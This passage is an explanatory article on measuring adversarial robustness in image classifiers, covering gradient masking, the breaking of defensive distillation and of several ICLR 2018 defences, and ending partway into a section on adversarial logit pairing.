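# Claims of adversarial robustness and the problem of gradient masking

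## How robustness is measured and how gradients mislead

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are in image recognition. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a faint pattern of altered pixels still looks like a stop sign to any person, but a neural network labels it a yield sign. The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past linear spam filters by adding harmless words to their messages, and around 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found a similar weakness in the deep networks that were then taking over computer vision.

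Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make it adversarially robust, so that small deliberate changes to an input no longer change its answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that follow-up work quickly proved most published defences wrong, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing. Researchers cannot test every possible altered image, so they base claims of robustness on failed attacks. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the allowed range of changes, or because the search missed the many that do.

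The purpose of a test affects its design. The operator of a malware filter faces opponents who profit from the filter's errors. Other developers use a simulated attacker to look for rare faults. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. Some researchers want to know how much machine perception still differs from human perception. All of them need an estimate of the worst case, which an average over random inputs cannot give.

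### Budgets, norms and accuracy

Without a limit on the changes the question would be trivial, since anyone can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Evaluators therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. A norm is a way of assigning a size to a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use for images:

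- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, with no limit on how many values change.

A change that is small in one of the three norms can be large in another. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has size 1 in all three. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Shifting all of them by 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, has an L-infinity size of only 0.031 but an L2 size of about 1.7.

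The budget is part of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may query, may change and is trying to achieve. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A claim of robustness covers only its own threat model. If the designers of a defence claim robustness up to an L2 length of 1.5, an adversarial example with a greater L2 length but a small L-infinity size is useful to know about but does not refute their claim. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum standard, arguing that a model that is not robust to these simple changes will almost certainly not be robust to more realistic ones.

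Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. An image counts only if the model gives the right label y to every altered version x′ within the budget:

robust accuracy = average over test images (x, y) of [ min over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

Here f(x′) is the model's label, and the bracket equals 1 if the label stays correct under every permitted change and 0 otherwise. The budget includes the unmodified image, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Some authors instead report the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. Both definitions require an exact minimum over a vast set of images, which is usually intractable to compute for a neural network.

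The same worst case can go into training. Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ so as to minimise the average loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the formula for the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed:

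min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The outer minimization is ordinary training, and the inner maximization is an attack, which the trainer approximates by searching for adversarial examples on each batch of images. This search adds a lot of computation. A model trained only on L-infinity examples also gains limited protection against attacks bounded by other norms.

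### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The weights stay fixed. For an L-infinity budget the steps are as follows:

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss for the correct label.
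3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Keep only the signs, and move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.

Each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. A targeted attack reverses the direction and lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants.

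PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues designed that method for speed, and Alexey Kurakin and colleagues later got better results by splitting the step into many smaller ones. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as each search needed to converge. They think the choice of optimiser matters far less than using an iterative method. Every variant depends on step 3, so if the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, more iterations will not fix the search.

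### Why the measured number is an upper bound

Suppose PGD changes the predicted label on 40 of 100 test images. Anyone can check those 40 adversarial examples. On the other 60 images, one attack with one set of settings found nothing. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60%, but further attacks could only lower that figure. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the real one. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget, which is much harder to obtain for a network of useful size.

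An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that no method does. Long tables of attacks that a model resists can obscure this, and Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised the habit of presenting them as evidence of strength. In his invented example, a defence has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks, and the third result is enough to show that it has failed.

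Reporting only the attack with the highest error rate can still understate a model's true error rate. If one attack fools the model only on the first of two test images and another only on the second, the error rate is 50% under each attack. But an attacker who tries both on each image and keeps whichever works succeeds every time, so the true error rate is 100%. With n images and n attacks that each succeed on a different image, the highest rate for any single attack is only 1/n. Goodfellow concluded that evaluators should take the worst result for each image before averaging, a procedure he called attack bundling. Repeated runs of PGD from random starting points are a simple case of it. He tested bundling on a model for MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. A PGD run of 1,000 steps was stronger than one of 40 steps, and a bundle of both with random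 noise was slightly stronger than either run.

Bundling assumes an attacker who can make several attempts before committing to one. An attacker with a private copy of the model can do this freely, but one who must submit every attempt to a company's server may run into limits. Evaluators therefore have to report the attacker's access as part of the result.

### Levels of access

Threat models differ most in what they let the attacker see. The main levels run from complete knowledge to none of the target's answers.

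| Access | What the attacker has | How an attack can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Full white-box | Architecture, weights and details of the defence | PGD on the target's own gradients |
| Confidence scores | The target's class probabilities for any submitted input | Estimate the gradient from how the scores shift under small changes |
| Labels only | The target's predicted class for any submitted input | A decision-based attack, which searches for the boundary where the label flips, or training a substitute on the labels |
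| Substitute model only | Another model for a similar task, and no answers from the target | A transfer attack: compute adversarial examples on the substitute and apply them to the target |

The last three are all black-box attacks, and they are stronger than they may sound. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can fool a model using only the labels it returns. They attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Starting with 100 images, they queried the target for labels and trained a substitute model on them. They then used the substitute's gradients to choose new images in directions where its output varied, queried the target again and retrained. After 800 queries, they ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute with ε = 0.3 and sent the resulting images to the targets. Amazon's model misclassified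 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. An ε of 0.3 lets each pixel change by almost a third of the full brightness range, so the figures are better evidence of transfer between models than of vulnerability to invisible changes.

Evaluators nonetheless prefer the white-box setting because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design. A defender may not rely on keeping the algorithm secret, but may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it.

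A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, because someone who has the weights can run the model privately and look only at its labels. With the same budget, the best white-box attack must therefore succeed at least as often as the best black-box attack. Robustness against every white-box attack implies robustness against every black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow.

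This containment argument concerns the best possible attacks, but evaluators only run particular ones, so the argument can help them detect a weak attack. If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same model at the same budget, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples, and its result overstates the model's robustness.

The results of Papernot and colleagues include an example of misleading gradients. They trained an MNIST network on single-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it with ε = 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10.12% of images when they computed it on the network itself, and on 38.54% when they computed it on a substitute model built without knowledge of the defence. A reader who saw only the first figure would have put robust accuracy near 90%, but it could not have been much above 60%. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead,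 both rates fell to about 1%. That looks far better, but two single-step attacks are weak evidence of robustness.

### A model with no gradient to follow

An attack that uses full knowledge of a network can do worse than guesswork with a stand-in model. A classifier with a single input number x is enough to show how. Its logit, the raw score before conversion into a probability, is z = 10x. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the model predicts class 1 whenever x is above 0. Suppose the input is x = 0.1, the correct label is class 1, and the attacker may change x by at most ε = 0.15, to any value from −0.05 to 0.25. Every value below 0 in that range is an adversarial example.

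The loss is −ln p, and its gradient is −10(1 − p). At x = 0.1 the logit is 1, p is about 0.73, and the gradient is about −2.7. The gradient is negative, so the loss rises as x falls. With steps of 0.05, PGD moves x from 0.1 to 0.05, then 0, then −0.05, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.97. At −0.05 the model predicts class 0, so the attack has succeeded.

Multiplying the logit by 100 gives z = 1000x. This doesn't change the sign of z for any x, so the model gives every input the same label as before and is exactly as vulnerable. But at x = 0.1 the logit is now 100, and p falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Computers usually run neural networks in 32-bit arithmetic, where the representable numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient, −1000(1 − p), is then exactly 0, and so is its sign. PGD therefore stays at x = 0.1 whether it runs for 40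 steps or 10,000, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

The sign step discards the size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. The attack fails only because the gradient rounds to zero. Doubling the precision to 64 bits would not help here, because the gap between 1 and the next smaller number would still be about 10⁻¹⁶.

An attacker can get around the obstacle in several simple ways. Dividing the logit by 100 before computing the loss restores the old gradient, and following the logit directly also works, since its slope is 1,000 everywhere. An attacker without the weights can compute the attack on the first model and transfer the answer, −0.05, or query a few values in the permitted range until the label flips. Random starts also help, because the gradient does not round to zero where x is below roughly 0.017. A random start in the permitted range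 succeeds a little over one time in five, and ten starts succeed about 92% of the time. Random starts are less reliable on images, which have thousands of dimensions.

### Defensive distillation

Something very similar happened to one of the first prominent defences. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted a method for compressing networks. The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. Their procedure first divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high T, records its probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at a high T. The defender then deploys the second network at T = 1.

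Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with a targeted L0 attack, which changes a few pixels (up to 112) by a large amount. They ran it on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with all nine wrong labels as targets. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy barely changed. They attributed this to distillation smoothing the model and shrinking its gradients, by factors of up to 10³⁰. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, whose normal range ends near 10⁻³⁸, so gradients this small are at least as consistent with a failure of the attack's search as with a smooth model. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot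 and McDaniel extended the claim to the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first re-measurement in July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During distillation, a network whose logits are divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed after training. The average size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before taking gradients and made two smaller changes to the L0 attack. It then reached its target label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network, but they warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack against distillation.

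Their longer paper replaced the repaired attack with three new ones, one for each norm, and all three succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. Under the older L0 attack, the success rate dropped rapidly as the temperature rose, just as the defence's inventors had reported. Under the new L2 attack, the temperature had no visible effect on how large a change the attacker needed (correlation −0.05). Distillation did raise the average L2 length of a successful targeted change on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, a modest gain beside the original claim. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

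Transfer attacks provided independent confirmation. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and found that they also fooled the distilled network. The substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues also worked at every temperature they tested, while the fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network. Four of the five inventors of defensive distillation co-wrote the paper on the substitute attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) later revised the procedure so that the training labels also reflect the first network's uncertainty.

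The black-box paper, presented at a conference in April 2017, introduced the term "gradient masking" for cases where a defence produces a model that "does not have useful gradients". Papernot and colleagues' plainest example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and so has no gradient. The model is still sensitive to changes in certain directions, and an attacker can learn those directions from another model. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that masking can make an optimisation-based attack fail without shrinking the set of adversarial examples. They recommend adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and Wagner had done this when they divided the logits by T.

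Some networks develop masked gradients during training even though their designers did not intend it. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design necessarily masks gradients, whether through non-differentiable operations, randomness or very deep computation.

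## The nine ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues studied defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a main venue for deep learning. Iterative attacks such as PGD were a standard part of evaluation by then, and the inventors of several new defences reported that their models withstood them. In a talk about the study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at the conference. They studied the nine that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. The study won a best paper award at another conference that year.

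The study names three of the four papers outside its scope. Two, by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and by Aman Sinha and colleagues, offer provable guarantees, which an attack cannot refute unless the proof contains an error. In the third, Florian Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against black-box attacks, so a successful white-box attack would not have contradicted their claim.

An earlier version of the study covered eight papers. A later version added a variant of adversarial training by Taesik Na and colleagues. Of the nine defences, only this one and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

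Athalye and colleagues tested each defence on data for which its inventors had claimed robustness. Where a paper covered both MNIST and a harder dataset, they attacked only the harder one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 1,000 random images and counted an attack as a success only if the model output a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder for the attacker. Their undefended networks had a clean accuracy of 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet. The attacker had full white-box access. If a defence used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the draws.

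### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "shattered" when it is non-existent or incorrect, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical instability. Many such defences put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the model computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor is meant to clean the image, for example by rounding its colour values or saving it as a JPEG file, and leaves it looking much the same. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes back through g to the pixels.

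Their answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker can pretend that g does nothing when computing the gradient, and use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

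Suppose a defence rounds a single input value to the nearest tenth, and the classifier behind it predicts class 1 for any value above 0.48. The input is 0.62, which rounds to 0.6, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.2. A tiny change to 0.62 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the true gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged. With BPDA, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at 0.6, which shows that lowering the value lowers the score for class 1, and so lowers the original input. Steps of 0.05 take it to 0.57, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.42. At 0.42 the rounded value drops to 0.4, which is below 0.48, so the classifier no longer predicts class 1.

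An attacker who ignored the rounding would have stopped at 0.47, where the undefended classifier already gives the wrong label. But the defence rounds 0.47 up to 0.5, so the full model still classifies the input correctly. BPDA avoids this mistake because it keeps the real defence in the forward pass and replaces it only in the backward pass.

The general version of BPDA applies to any layer that blocks the gradient, including layers whose output looks nothing like their input. The attacker finds a differentiable function that roughly matches the layer and uses it only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

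### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) proposed a new way of feeding colour values to a network. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. The encoding was meant to break this linearity.

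It replaces each colour value x, a number between 0 and 1, with a row of l zeros and ones. Entry k of the row is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 is encoded as 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6). The row fills from the left as the value rises, like the column of a thermometer. A budget of ε = 0.031 lets the attacker move 0.66 anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691, but this does not change the code. The same budget can lower 0.61 to 0.579, which switches off one entry. The attacker can change the code only for values near a threshold, and the derivative of the code is zero away from the thresholds.

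Ordinary PGD cannot run on such an input, so Buckman et al. built a white-box attack for it called Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). A thermometer-encoded network with ordinary training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack at ε = 0.031. Adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA per batch raised accuracy to about 80%. In their abstract, they presented this as an increase in state-of-the-art accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack, from 50.00% to 79.16%.

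They also ran a transfer attack, in which they computed adversarial examples on a standard adversarially trained model without the encoding and applied them to their own model. Its accuracy fell to 67%.

Of every 100 test images, 80 survived the white-box attack, LS-PGA, but only 67 survived the transfer attack. At least 13 images therefore had adversarial examples that LS-PGA missed despite having full access to the model. Since measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the inventors' own data showed that the model's real robust accuracy was no more than 67%. Athalye and colleagues read the gap as evidence of shattered gradients. But the two results could not show how far below 67% the real figure lay, because the transfer attack was also weak and did not take the encoding into account.

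The 50% accuracy of the network with ordinary training was also a hint. An undefended CIFAR-10 network has almost no accuracy at ε = 0.031, and it would be surprising if changing the input format alone made that much difference.

To attack the encoding with BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function that resembles it. They used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up to a whole number gives back the thermometer code. (The paper prints the rounding as downward, which would turn all ten entries into zeros.) Each entry above zero rises at the same rate as x, so its derivative is 1, while the others have derivative 0. The attacker runs the network on the true code, finds the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry, and adds up the first six gradients to find whether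 to raise or lower that colour value.

With this attack, the accuracy of the network with ordinary training fell to 1% at ε = 0.015, about half the claimed budget, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues saw no measurable improvement over a network without the encoding. For the adversarially trained version, they first reproduced the 80% figure under LS-PGA, which shows that they were testing a comparable model. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 30%. (The earlier version of the study gave 20%.)

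That is well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding, so the encoding had made the model less robust. They attributed this to the attack used during training, LS-PGA, which found comparatively weak examples for the network to learn to resist.

### Image cleaning and a detector

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed cleaning ImageNet photographs before classification. They tried cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and reducing the number of colour levels, along with two more elaborate methods. One drops random pixels and fills them in by total variance minimisation, which favours smooth images. The other, image quilting, replaces every 5-by-5-pixel patch of the picture with one from a collection of clean images.

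Guo and colleagues' white-box attacks failed, and they attributed much of this to the attacker's lack of access to the random choices made at test time. Athalye and colleagues defeated cropping and rescaling by averaging over those choices. They defeated the other four transformations with BPDA, treating each as if it left the image unchanged. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

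Xingjun Ma and colleagues used gradients in a different way. They studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbours are spread out. If rᵢ(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of clean images, the estimate from k neighbours is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) ]⁻¹

When all k neighbours are about equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and the LID is large. Ma and colleagues measured the distances between a network's internal activations at each layer. They found much higher LIDs for adversarial examples than for normal images, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They also tried an attack designed to produce both a wrong label and a low LID, but it never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change.

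An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to changes in the image's k nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how to move relative to the current neighbours, but other images replace them as the image moves, so the direction is misleading. The researchers ignored the detector rather than try to repair this gradient, and generated adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. Within ε = 0.015, these examples cut the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

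### Stochastic gradients

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time the model runs. This changes the gradient too, so an attacker who computes it only once gets a direction that works for that run but may not work for the next.

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, is an attack on the average behaviour of the model. Athalye and some other colleagues had developed it a year earlier, to make adversarial examples that survive changes such as rotation. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, the attacker optimises the expected output, written E, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

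∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

At every step, the attacker draws k new transformations, computes the gradient under each, and moves in the average direction. Averaging partly cancels the random errors. Ten independent draws reduce the typical error by a factor of about three, and taking many steps averages it out further. The attacker does not need to know which transformation the defender will draw.

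Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding as a defence for ImageNet classifiers and also entered it in a competition. The defence rescales a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size r between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position on a blank square of 331 by 331 pixels. An image of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 possible patterns over all sizes. Xie and colleagues tested attacks on the bare classifier, on one fixed pattern and on a small fixed set of patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge.

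EOT samples a few new patterns at each step, so it does not need to go through all of them. According to Athalye and colleagues, the earlier attack failed because it used the same set of patterns throughout. Its adversarial examples fitted that set and did not carry over to the patterns the defence drew later.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. This slightly lowers clean accuracy. Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP only with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each of many steps. They also had to clip the gradients, which exploded because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0%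 at ε = 0.031.

A randomised model can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also reported results under a rule that favours the defender, in which an attack succeeds only if the model mislabels the image on all ten runs. Under that rule, the accuracy of SAP at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%, and that of random resizing and padding was 0.0%.

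### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The last kind of obfuscated gradient comes from very long computations. To find the gradient of a chain of operations, a computer multiplies their derivatives. If a defence runs a loop of 1,000 steps and each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the result is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, the result is above 10⁴¹, which becomes infinity.

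Loops like this appear in defences that "purify" an image with a generative model, a network that has learned what normal images look like. The defence searches for a normal-looking image close to the input and classifies that one instead. If g is the search, an attacker can avoid differentiating through it by changing variables. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), with a differentiable function h whose outputs the search leaves alone:

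g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z, so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The formula no longer contains the loop. The attacker follows the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z, which passes through h only once. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

They tried it on Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, taken from a generative adversarial network, to turn a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. Given an input x, it searches by gradient descent for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z). Samangouei and colleagues attacked the defence by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, their attack succeeded only 30% of the time against the most vulnerable version and less than 5% of the time against the strongest. As with the LID detector, an unlimited attack that mostly fails is a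 sign of broken gradients.

With G in the role of h, Athalye and colleagues minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, the second pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between them. The attack succeeded on every image after 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. The average change was only 1.46 times the size needed to fool an undefended classifier. Images produced by the generator could therefore still be adversarial.

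But this attack fails against Defense-GAN as implemented. It relies on a perfect search, which would return G(z) unchanged. The real search is approximate and returns a slightly different image, which is often no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA against the real system and succeeded on 45% of images, so Defense-GAN is the one defence they broke only partly. It is unclear whether the other 55% of images have no adversarial example within the budget or the attack failed to find one.

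PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses nearly the same idea with a different generative model, PixelCNN. Song and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie in regions where the model assigns low probability, so PixelDefend searches within a small distance of each input for a highly probable image. They ruled out attacks on the complete system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. But PixelDefend keeps its output close to its input by design, which is the only condition the simple form of BPDA needs. Athalye and colleagues treated the purification step as the identity in the backward pass, and the attack worked.

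The table gives the main results. The inventors tested their defences against attacks of very different strength, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy reported by the inventors | Accuracy under the new attack | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 80% | 30% | The inventors' own transfer attack gave 67% |
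| Image cleaning | ImageNet, normalised L2 0.01 | Over 60% for the strongest versions | 0% | Each transformation attacked separately |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | None | 2% | Not proposed as a defence; 97% of the attack images passed the detector |
| SAP | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Single-step tests only | 0% | Below 10% if the model must be wrong ten times out of ten |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% | The 32.8% counts only images that the model first classified correctly |
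| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Tested with PixelCNN++, a related model that was available ready-trained |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005 per pixel | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% | The budget is over twice the average change (0.0019) that fools an undefended model |

### Why adversarial training survived

Athalye and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues, and measured 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. This did not contradict Madry and colleagues' claims. Their method produces an ordinary network with different weights and adds no rounding, randomness or search loop, so an attacker can compute the network's gradients in the usual way.

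A network without such parts can still learn to mask its gradients, as happened with the models trained on single-step examples. Here, iterative attacks found adversarial examples for about half of the test images, which counts against masking because it means the gradients are useful to an attacker. Madry and colleagues had also checked in their own paper for every warning sign of masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

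The type of attack used in training probably also matters. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust or by making the trainer's attack fail, and a single-step attack is easier to defeat in this second way than PGD with many steps. The thermometer-encoded network, trained against the weaker LS-PGA, fits this explanation.

With a robust accuracy of 47%, the model still fails on more than half of all images when each colour value can change by up to 8 brightness levels, while an undefended network gets 95% of unmodified images right. Earlier work had also found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues suggested that other researchers attack this model, because they had not been able to break it at all. They also suggested attacking Defense-GAN on MNIST.

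### Replies and objections

By the talk's estimate, most of the papers spent about half their length on evaluation. But the evaluations mainly used existing attacks, and a defence can stop those without stopping an attack designed specifically against it.

Guo and colleagues replied that image quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know the exact quilting process. Athalye and colleagues printed this reply in a footnote and did not dispute it. The reply is narrower than the original argument about randomness. The study's attacks had already succeeded without access to the random draws. The reply depends on keeping the process itself secret, which a defender should not rely on under Kerckhoffs' principle. A private collection of patches might count as a small secret that the principle allows, but the study did not test quilting with one.

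Ma and colleagues stressed that they had proposed LID as a way to study adversarial examples and had never meant it as a defence, although they also argued that a detector based on it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this purpose but tested the detector because other researchers might want to use it as a defence. Their result also casts doubt on the scientific claim. If high-confidence adversarial examples have a normal LID, a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks and not a property of adversarial examples in general.

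Another objection was that some defences have several parts, which the study broke separately. Athalye and colleagues conceded this in the talk. Citing earlier experiments by He and colleagues, they replied that a combination of weak defences is usually weak too, unless there is reason to think that the parts cover each other's weaknesses. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that the particular combinations in question are weak. They also said that they had usually not tested the defences together with adversarial training. In the two such combinations the paper reports, PixelDefend added nothing to adversarial training and thermometer encoding made it worse.

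Athalye and colleagues also reject the argument that a defence is robust because attacks on it are slow. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds for one model and one second for another, the first model is no more robust, because both have adversarial examples. The extra time could still have practical value for a company that limits queries, but a defender who relies on it is making a claim about the attacker's resources and would have to state it in the threat model.

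Only four of the defences had complete public source code, so Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild the others from the papers. A very low accuracy in their re-measurement might come from an error in the study, such as a faulty copy of the defence. To guard against this, they reproduced the original claims under the original, weaker attacks, showed their results to the inventors, and published their code for every defence and attack.

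Inventors sometimes respond to a successful attack by changing the defence to block it. Athalye and colleagues argue that this proves little, because a modified defence needs a new attack adapted to it. Years later, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reported that a defence newly accepted at this leading computer security conference had a bug in its evaluation code. Changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. When he told the inventors, they proposed an additional component to prevent the attack. By the standard of the 2018 study, this made it a new defence that needed testing from the start.

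## Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial training had remained effective on CIFAR-10, but nobody had yet made the PGD version work on ImageNet. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow at Google Brain took up that problem in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. One obstacle was training time. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. They trained on 53 machines with one GPU each, and a run took about six days.

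They trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and added a penalty to the loss. For a batch of m images, the new loss is

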